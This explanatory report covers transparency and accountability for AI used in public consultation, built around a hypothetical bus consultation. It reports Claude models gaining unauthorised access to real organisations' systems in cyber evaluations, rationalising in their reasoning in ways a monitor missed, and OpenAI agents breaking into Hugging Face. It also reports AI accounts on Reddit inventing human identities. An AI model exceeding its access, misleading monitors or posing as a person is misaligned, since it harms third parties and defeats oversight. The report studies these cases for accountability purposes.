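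### Explaining one's own mistakes

An operator that discloses a failure also chooses how to explain it. The best-documented recent examples come from companies testing the hacking skills of AI agents, not from AI used in consultations. They are relevant because the companies published their explanations, and one company changed its explanation within weeks.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had mistakenly told the models that the test had no internet access. It reviewed 141,006 test runs to find the incidents, and the two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure",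 meaning that the main fault lay in the set-up of the test, because the models believed that the real systems were part of a simulation.

The evidence for what the models believed came largely from their written reasoning. On the day of the announcement, Tim Hua argued on the forum LessWrong that the models had been rationalising, and urged Anthropic to examine their internal states before deciding what they believed. MINT Research, which summarises the dispute, reports that Anthropic revised its diagnosis on 31 August. Anthropic still blamed the test set-up, but now also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

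In a later, longer assessment, Anthropic concedes that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models wrote. It had since rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence, much like the knockout test on resident 368's message. The model involved in the most serious incident didn't meaningfully change its behaviour when it saw clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The reruns are considerably better evidence than the model's own account, though Anthropic describes its analyses of the model's internal state as only weakly suggestive.

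Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of test runs that its first search had missed. Staff came across the runs in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The outside review had therefore improved the company's account before the reviewers reported anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

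Anthropic deserves some credit for looking for incidents that nobody had complained about, warning in July that its understanding might change, and publishing the correction. But the first explanation was the one that suited the company best, and it came from the company's own staff working quickly. An operator that has to disclose something quickly would do better to publish what happened and leave the cause open. In the bus consultation, the council can report the next day that the AI hid a warning about a crossing for two hours. It would be glad to believe that this was an isolated problem with a threshold, but it should wait for the test that replaces "killed" with "hit" before saying so.

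Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. Even with this access, METR depends on Anthropic to have kept and found all the records, and the missed set shows that a company can leave some out by accident.

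In OpenAI's case, outside accounts appeared alongside the company's much sooner. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 26 August it published a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood published their own reports the same day. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them, not to steal the answers. Anthropic's first account was wrong about motive, so it is useful to have a judgement of motive from outside the company in OpenAI's case.

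In its assessment, Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads the models' reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. It found that the monitor would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to conclude that nothing real was at stake. An auditor who uses AI to look for wrongly hidden messages should therefore show it the messages first, without the moderator's explanations.

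### An AI that nobody disclosed

Self-reporting fails most completely when operators hide the AI from participants. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the users in April.

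Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the researchers' justification that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had manually reviewed every comment to make sure none was harmful. Yet their accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and the findings important.

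The researchers may have read every comment, but they evidently approved one from an invented rape victim, so we learn little from their statement unless we know what they counted as harmful. The same applies when a council writes "staff reviewed all hidden messages" without publishing the standard they applied.

Outsiders could read the comments themselves instead of relying on the researchers' description, because Reddit had its own copy and let the moderators release it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed all 1,532 comments.

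| What the AI did | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to other people's identity or claimed one of its own | 1,030 | 67.2% |
| Claimed an identity of its own | 657 | 42.9% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 991 | 64.7% |
| Appealed to outside sources | 1,146 | 74.8% |

An AI has no nationality, profession or childhood, so its claims to a human identity were inventions. The few personas in the moderators' announcement could have been rare accidents, but 657 comments are a pattern. A language model labelled the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed found no systematic mistakes in the 100 identity labels they checked. The figures for personal experience and outside sources rely on a check from an earlier study, so they are somewhat less certain. Jaidka and Ahmed also found that the AI appealed to authority more often than human commenters do, but the human figures come from other studies,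 and the two still need to be compared within the same discussions.

The archive doesn't show which version of the Zurich team's system, or which model, wrote each comment. The team ran three versions. One wrote generic replies, one tailored replies to the user's apparent age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, and one had been trained on comments that had changed people's minds. Without that information, nobody can use the archive to find out whether tailoring led the AI to invent more identities. The system also drafted 16 replies to each post before choosing one, and the archive includes only the chosen reply.

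The bus council's log includes details such as the model version, but the council holds the only full copy. Reddit's archive lacked those details, though it was outside the AI operator's control. An outsider needs both a copy of the discussion that the operator can't edit and a log of what the AI was doing at the time.

### What each check can catch

No single check would catch every problem in the bus consultation, as the table shows.

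| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor reads the sealed log | Totals that don't match the entries; reasons that don't fit the messages | Anything the software never recorded |
| An auditor compares the log with an independent recording | Messages or times that differ from what residents saw | Phone calls and emails outside the discussion |
| An auditor reruns the AI on stored messages | Causes that the AI's explanation left out | How a version behaved that the vendor has since withdrawn |
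| Researchers study a redacted log | Patterns that nobody at the council looked for | Whatever the council removed |
| Someone interviews staff and residents | Pressure, unwritten instructions, conversations off the record | What people never noticed, have forgotten or are afraid to mention |

Of these checks, operators most often lack the independent recording. For written discussions, a university could run a server that receives each message when the resident sends it, and a copy of what the rest of the group sees. Unlike the log's hash chain, this recording can show that an entry was wrong from the start. The vendor's copy would be a poor substitute if the dispute is about the vendor's software. Residents would have to know about the recording, and the university would have to protect it as carefully as the council protects the full log.

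Interviews are cheap, and they cover what no software records. If a manager told Moderator B to stop restoring messages about the crossing, she is the person most likely to reveal it, but she won't if her contract forbids it or her manager reads the transcript. The council should let its staff share confidential information with the auditor, as Anthropic did for METR, and the auditor should keep staff names out of the report. Residents can be just as useful. If someone remembers a message that appears in neither the log nor the recording, the auditor at least knows which evening to look at.

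Researchers need less access than auditors but more freedom, because they can study things the council would not have thought to count, such as how often an AI claims a profession. The council can reasonably ask for personal details to be removed before publication, but it shouldn't approve the research questions or the conclusions, because it would then again be deciding what gets measured and reported.

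Even a willing council lacks access to some evidence. Most New York employers rent their hiring tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither they nor the auditors they hire typically have direct access to the vendor's system or training data. The contract clause that gives the council access to the vendor's logs should therefore also cover the system and its training data.

### How many groups to check

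Suppose someone at the council altered the logs of 4 of the 100 groups, and a university has recordings of all 100. Comparing a log with a recording line by line takes time, so the auditor picks 20 groups at random.

The first altered group escapes if it is among the 80 that the auditor didn't pick, which has a probability of 80/100. If it escapes, 79 of the other 99 groups are also outside the sample, so the second escapes with a probability of 79/99. The same reasoning applies to the remaining two:

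80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 = 0.40

The auditor has a 40% chance of missing all four, and so a 60% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor picks 50 of the 100 groups, the chance of finding at least one rises to 94%.

| Altered groups | Auditor checks 10 | Auditor checks 20 | Auditor checks 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 35% | 60% | 94% |
| 10 | 67% | 90% | 99.9% |

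Random checks are good at finding widespread tampering but can easily miss a single altered group. If the council hid only what happened in group 37, a random sample of 20 groups would miss it four times out of five. The auditor should therefore check every group that a resident complained about, then draw the random sample from the rest. The auditor should keep the two sets of results separate, because groups with complaints will probably have more problems than the others and would distort any estimate for the whole consultation.

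The logs may be inaccurate even if the auditor finds no differences in 20 random groups. If four groups had been altered, a sample of 20 would still miss all of them 40% of the time. That probability falls below 5% only if 13 or more groups were altered. The auditor can therefore claim little more than "We found no differences in 20 groups, which makes tampering on a large scale unlikely."

These percentages assume that auditors notice every alteration in the groups they check. If an auditor spots an altered log only 70% of the time, the chance of catching at least one of the four in a sample of 20 falls from 60% to 46%. Reading 20 groups properly may well be better than skimming 30.

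The auditor should draw the groups only after the council has published the log's final fingerprint. If the council learns in advance which groups the auditor will check, it can leave those alone and alter the others. Using the next public lottery numbers for the draw would also show the council that the auditor hadn't picked the groups to embarrass it.

A log and a recording can differ without any tampering. Two clocks may disagree by a minute, or the recording may have dropped a message when the connection failed. But if nobody can explain a difference, it's worth paying to compare all 100 groups, because a sample containing one altered log gives only a rough estimate of how many there are.

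### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Employers in New York hire the auditors who test their software. Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the company or in the outcome of the audit, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year arguably has one. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law hasn't effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it doesn't clearly define "independent auditor". Auditors, software vendors and employers are left to settle among themselves what the term means in practice. Similar problems occur outside AI. *Null Compliance* cites studies of air pollution that found false data from both regulated companies and third-party auditors.

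For the buses, the council will have to pay for the audit, because nobody else has a reason to. But the committee or a public audit office could choose the auditor instead of the transport department, fix the fee before the work starts, and pay it whatever the auditor finds. The auditor should also publish the findings directly. In New York the employer posts the audit, so an employer can pay for one and not publish it.

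Control over time and scope can limit an auditor as much as control over money. Anthropic states that it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but the agreement still allows Anthropic to refuse an extension. The council's contract could avoid this by letting the auditor extend the work up to a fixed limit without asking, and widen the sample after an unexplained difference. The committee should also know about less obvious conflicts of interest, such as a university department receiving research money from the vendor, even though the department may be honest.

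The audit report should therefore begin by stating who chose the auditor, who paid, what the auditor saw, and who could change the text before publication. It should also list what the auditor asked for and didn't get. If the council refused to hand over the two moderators' emails, the committee can then ask for them itself.

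## How a report leads to questions, corrections and sanctions

Even if an auditor confirms that the AI hid a warning about the Mill Road crossing for two hours, the AI may hide similar warnings next year. To prevent that, someone has to read the report, compare it with a promise or a rule, be entitled to ask about any difference, get an answer, and be able to impose a sanction if the answer is bad. The table shows these steps for the bus consultation.

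| Step | How it might go | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A councillor reads about the hidden warning | The report comes out after the vote on the routes |
| Comparing | The council promised in April that the AI would hide only personal abuse | The council promised only "a respectful discussion" |
| Asking | She questions the head of transport consultation at a public meeting | Only resident 368 noticed, and nobody has to reply to her |
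| Answering | He admits that the AI reacts to the word "killed" and agrees to fix it | He replies that the council takes all feedback seriously |
| Imposing a cost | The committee won't approve the routes until he has fixed it | The committee has no vote on the routes |

### When disclosure changes behaviour

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares eight American policies that force organisations to publish facts about themselves. It describes a cycle in which an organisation publishes information, readers act on it, and the organisation notices and responds. Readers' actions don't always advance the policy's aim. If nutrition labels lead shoppers to buy biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease.

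Their best example is the hygiene grade that Los Angeles County has required restaurants to display since 1997. Diners see an A, B or C at the door, understand it at once, and can eat somewhere else. Restaurants with a C lost revenue, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Of the eight policies, only restaurant grades and corporate financial reporting became a routine part of decisions for both the people reading the information and the organisations publishing it.

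A bus consultation has few of these advantages, because residents who dislike how the council treated their comments can't take them to a rival council. These residents are more like the workers in another of the eight cases, whose employers had to post data sheets about dangerous chemicals. One study found that workers understood only about 60% of the information. Many also found it daunting to change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

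Mortgage disclosure is a more useful model for the council. American banks have to publish who gets their loans, by race, income and neighbourhood. Few mortgage applicants look at the figures, but community groups used them to document racial discrimination and then negotiated with the banks. Fung and colleagues found that executives gave these lending patterns little attention in daily business but a great deal when they wanted to merge with another bank, because critics could then challenge their record before a regulator. The committee's vote on the routes gives residents a similar opportunity. A disability charity has far more influence if it raises the missing comments on wheelchair access a week before the vote than a month after it.

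American law also requires large companies to give 60 days' notice before they close a plant. The notice is simple and reaches the right people, but it rarely changes anything because the company made its decision long before. A transparency report that comes out after the council has ordered the new timetables has the same problem.

Readers can also pressure an organisation into making the wrong changes. Journalists ranked factories by the pounds of toxic chemicals they released, as if every pound were equally dangerous, which encouraged companies to reduce the weight of their releases instead of the risk. Some companies lowered only the reported figure, by changing how they estimated it. If the local paper treats all 400 of the AI's interventions as censorship, the council's easiest way to get better coverage is to stop the AI from prompting quiet residents, which would make the discussion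 worse.

### AI companies that consult the public

Several AI companies have asked members of the public how AI should behave. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) compares the purpose, design and outcomes of projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. These are worth assessing separately, since a company can run an excellent discussion and then change nothing. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* notes that there is no standard framework for evaluating such processes, and proposes one based on how democratically an organisation makes decisions in a given area. A company that consults widely but keeps every decision for itself would presumably not score well.

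Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 project in which the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked people to write rules for a chatbot. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public opinion with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) covers the third of Meta's forums, held in October 2024. All three projects either used AI or other software at some stage between the participants and the result, or followed a model of discussion that does, so the companies were partly using AI to consult people about AI.

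| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta with Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 Americans | Over 1,000 people living in 19 countries | Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey |
| Task | Vote on rules and propose new ones | Rank four answers to each prompt | Discuss how AI agents should interact with users |
| Published | Method, data, code, the resulting rules, test results | Method, data, a list of limitations | Questions, recruitment, analysis of the results |
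| What the company did | Trained an experimental model on the public's rules | Adopted some changes, deferred or rejected others | Stanford's summary lists no decisions by Meta |
| Duty to answer participants | None described | None described | None described |

Anthropic is the most candid about its own choices. The Collective Intelligence Project cut the participants' 1,127 statements to 275 by removing those it considered hateful, duplicate, irrelevant, technically infeasible or otherwise unsuitable. Anthropic gives examples of removed statements and accepts that reasonable people could disagree with the decisions. Staff then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. Anthropic also discloses that it screened out people who hadn't recently discussed and read about generative AI, and that it probably made a mistake by training two models with different rules on the same set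 of prompts. It published the data from before and after processing, so critics can look for statements that disappeared.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the model trained on the public's rules did as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. But Anthropic had made no promise to use the public's rules in its products, so critics had no commitment to hold it to. Anthropic later reported in its Claude 3 model card that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. This changed a product, but Anthropic alone chose the principle. Publishing the project as a research paper let other researchers examine the method but gave participants no more power.

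OpenAI went further by publishing which proposed changes to the Model Spec it would adopt and which it wouldn't, and by identifying two areas where practical difficulties had held it back. Participants' rankings matched the Model Spec about 80% of the time. Most mismatches involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure needs careful interpretation because participants never compared the answers with the Model Spec themselves. An OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the answers based on its own interpretation of the document, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might interpret it differently. Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposals, which OpenAI reviewed internally. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so a participant whose ranking OpenAI had misread could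 not object before the decision.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Model Spec a public reference point that people can use to critique the company. Anyone can point to a sentence in it and to a model's answer that contradicts that sentence. But in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI wrote only that it wanted to consider "much more broad public input" in the future. It didn't promise to adopt popular changes, so a participant can't show that it broke a promise to do so.

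Meta's forum had the best evidence about the effect of discussion. Another 1,033 people answered the surveys without taking part, so the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab could separate the effect of the discussion from changes that would have happened anyway. The lab treats the five countries as five independent deliberations, which should stop anyone from presenting the average as the opinion of the world. But a control group can only show whether the forum changed participants' minds, so users need a list of decisions to see whether it changed Meta's products.

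All three projects therefore get stuck between comparing and asking. Journalists can question these companies, but a press office can ignore them. A company could fix much of this by announcing in advance that it will adopt, or publicly answer within 60 days, every proposal supported by, say, 70% of participants in each opinion group.

### A fraud model and a promise about appeals

Public bodies are easier to question because the law gives people some standing to do so. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Staff make the final decision. In February 2024 the department's fairness analysis found statistically significant differences between groups in the outcomes of the model's referrals, but that summer the department said publicly that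 the model raised no immediate concerns about discrimination.

Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Guardian reported on it in December 2024. The request worked because the Act normally gives public bodies 20 working days to respond and lets people complain to a regulator if they refuse. The charity could then compare the internal document with the public assurance. MPs later asked questions in Parliament, and the department went on to publish fairness analyses itself. Nobody could have used the Act to get the same kind of document from Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta.

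The answers were less satisfactory because the department had blacked out which groups the model treated worse, on the grounds that fraudsters might use the information. People who suspected that the model had unfairly singled them out therefore couldn't tell whether they belonged to an affected group. The questions also imposed no sanction by themselves. A freedom-of-information request can make the department release a document and a parliamentary question can oblige a minister to reply, but critics would need a court, or a minister worried enough to act, to make the department withdraw a model.

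The British government had earlier promised to help people challenge decisions made with algorithms. It made this commitment in its 2021–2023 action plan for the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose members make public commitments to openness. Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability (UK0100)* records that the government completed the commitment, which had "No Notable Results".

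Both verdicts can be right because the government had promised two modest tasks. It would look into mapping the existing legal rights of appeal, and research what the public knew about them. Officials did the first task as part of work on a data protection bill, and decided not to include appeal mechanisms while the algorithmic recording standard was still a pilot. Under the second, they finished the standard, published the first records and held discussions with around 100 private-sector representatives. The reviewer rated the commitment's ambition as low. The plan also lists the second task as starting in April 2022 and ending in March 2022, presumably a misprint, which makes the deadline useless.

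The case fails at the comparison step, because a check would find both tasks done even though people who wanted to challenge a decision were no better off. A promise such as "by January 2023, every letter about an algorithm-assisted decision will explain how to appeal" would have been much harder to keep without helping them.

### Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements

Taiwan's 2024 assembly is unusual because a law followed it. Scammers were using AI to put the faces and voices of well-known people into advertisements for fake investments and cures. Taiwan's digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 randomly selected people and chose by lottery 447 who reflected the population. They met online in 44 rooms, where AI transcribed the discussion, sorted the arguments and identified areas of agreement. In a 2026 speech, Tang reported that 85% endorsed the main package of recommendations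 and that the rest could live with it.

The participants discussed how platforms should verify advertisers and who should be liable when a deepfake causes losses. In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which makes large platforms verify advertisers and lets the government fine the platforms. In May 2025 the ministry used the Act to fine Meta NT$1 million, around US$33,000, over advertisements that didn't disclose who was behind them. The recommendations therefore led to a fine, but for a platform rather than for the ministry that ran the assembly. If the AI had left out a participant's objection, the Act would have given that participant no remedy.

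It's also hard to know how much the assembly contributed to the law, because with so many fraud victims, the government might have passed something similar anyway. DemocracyNext's *Democracy Needs AI That Listens* describes the recommendations as concrete enough to become law, but it isn't independent confirmation. An AI model that Tang had trained on Tang's own writing wrote that half of the newsletter. Better evidence would be a table that matched each recommendation with a clause of the Act and showed which clauses officials had drafted before the assembly met.

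Tang also claims that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year, "because we gave people a voice". The fines and the duty to verify advertisers are more direct explanations. The figure comes from the politician who was responsible for the policy, and it covers only one kind of scam. For example, if scammers went from running 1,000 advertisements with a famous face and 1,000 without to running 60 with and 1,900 without, impersonation would fall by 94% but the total would fall by only 2%. Police figures for money lost to online advertisements before and after the Act would be a better test of whether people were safer, but they still couldn't separate the assembly's effect from that of the fines.

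### Tying the report to a consequence

The bus council can make most of these failures less likely by deciding what will follow the report before it knows what the report will contain. It could publish this timetable in April:

- 31 May: the discussion closes.
- 30 June: the council publishes the report.
- 31 July: the department answers every recommendation.
- 15 September: the committee votes on the routes.

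The order matters more than the exact dates. The committee gets six weeks to study the answers while it can still refuse to approve the routes. The council should deposit the timetable with the outside archive that holds its reports, so nobody can move a deadline without readers noticing.

The answers themselves belong in a table with one row for each recommendation. These are invented:

| Recommendation | Response | Reason | Already planned? | Who is responsible, and by when |
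|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a later last bus to the northern estates | Accepted | Enough drivers are available | No | Head of bus operations, 10 January |
| Use wheelchair-accessible buses on all ten routes | Accepted for eight | The buses on two routes are on lease until 2028 | Yes, for five | Fleet manager, 1 March |
| Make the Mill Road crossing safer | Passed to highways | The transport department doesn't control crossings | No | Head of highways, reply by 31 August |
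| Keep the stop on Station Street | Rejected | It has 11 passengers a day | No | Head of transport planning, answered |
| Stop the AI from hiding accident reports | Accepted | Tests showed that it reacts to "killed" | No | Head of transport consultation, retest by 31 August |

The column for existing plans stops the council from taking credit for changes it would have made anyway. A reader who sees only "adopted" can't tell whether the council planned a change before or after residents asked for it. Residents asked for accessible buses on ten routes and will get them on eight, but the council had already planned five, so the consultation can account for at most three. OpenAI's internal review also weighed participants' preferences alongside product changes already under way.

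Recommendations marked "Passed to highways" are the most likely to be left undone, so that row needs a name and a date as much as the others do. The council should also keep the original wording of each recommendation. Otherwise it can shorten "use wheelchair-accessible buses on all ten routes" to "improve accessibility" and mark it as accepted in full.

Naming a responsible person helps partly because that person has to read the report. Fung and colleagues report that when a law made chief executives sign their companies' pollution reports, some said it forced them to look at their total pollution for the first time. The person named in the bus report also needs enough authority to change what is being questioned. It would be unfair, for example, to make Moderator B responsible for a threshold her manager set.

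If nothing happens when a deadline passes, a department that doesn't want to answer can wait until residents lose interest. The council could decide in April that any unanswered recommendation automatically goes on the agenda of the committee's next public meeting, with the responsible person present. Ignoring a recommendation would then take the department more time than answering it. DemocracyNext's newsletter also proposes public repair logs, which would show readers whether an accepted correction was made. For the last row of the table, the log would link to the new test results on messages containing "killed" and "hit".

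Civic AI, Tang and Green's framework, goes further with "engagement contracts" that include deadlines and escrowed funds, which a third party holds until agreed conditions are met. In an invented contract for the buses, the council owes the vendor £100,000 and places £20,000 of it in escrow. The vendor gets the £20,000 if it hands over the complete log within 14 days and corrects the problem with accident reports by 31 August.

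The sum in escrow must be large enough to make the correction worthwhile for the vendor. If the correction costs £15,000 and there is a 50% chance that anyone would notice its absence, doing nothing costs the vendor an average of 0.5 × £20,000 = £10,000. A vendor that cares only about money will therefore leave the problem alone. To prevent this, the sum must exceed the cost of the correction divided by the chance of detection, here £15,000 ÷ 0.5 = £30,000. The council could also keep the sum at £20,000 and raise the chance of detection above 75%, for example by testing the system itself on 1 September.

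Escrow works less well against the council, because the £20,000 it would forfeit for ignoring residents would come from those residents' taxes. That money could pay for an independent review of the summary, so that residents at least get something for it, but a delayed vote is probably a more effective threat. Someone outside the department also has to decide whether it has met the conditions. The conditions should be as plain as "published by 31 July", because one such as "residents feel heard" would lead to an argument about the survey.

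### When publication replaces change

Critics of transparency policies object that organisations can publish a report instead of fixing problems. The British commitment on algorithms supports this objection. It began with people who couldn't find out how to appeal, but its most visible product was a form for officials to fill in. A company can also gain a reputation for listening by publishing a careful account of a consultation, whatever it does with the results. The report may even make complaints easier to dismiss, since the council can tell resident 368 that it has already dealt with her concerns "in full" on page 40.

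The fraud model is a good reason to keep publishing. Without the fairness analysis, MPs would have had only the department's assurance that there was nothing to worry about. The analysis was useful because it reported specific measurements, rather than just the department's commitment to fairness, and because outsiders could obtain it.

Publishing a transparency report is less likely to replace change when the department promises a result that people can see outside the report. If it promises that "the AI will leave accident reports up", people can look for those messages, but it can keep a promise to "review our approach to moderation" without changing anything. Someone outside the department should then check whether it has kept its promise, and each new report should open with whatever remains unfinished from the last one. If the crossing at Mill Road appears there three years in a row,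 a reporter can write the story with little knowledge of AI.

Harsher sanctions aren't always better, however. Fear of lawsuits gave New York employers a motive to hide bad audits, and the council's staff could react to penalties similarly. If the committee cuts the department's budget because staff reversed 30% of the AI's decisions to hide a message, the easiest way to improve next year's figure is to restore fewer messages. Moderator B can restore a message about a dangerous crossing in two minutes, but she may then hesitate to do it. The committee should therefore reserve its heaviest penalties for missing reports, false entries and ignored deadlines, and be more lenient about mistakes that the department found, disclosed and corrected.
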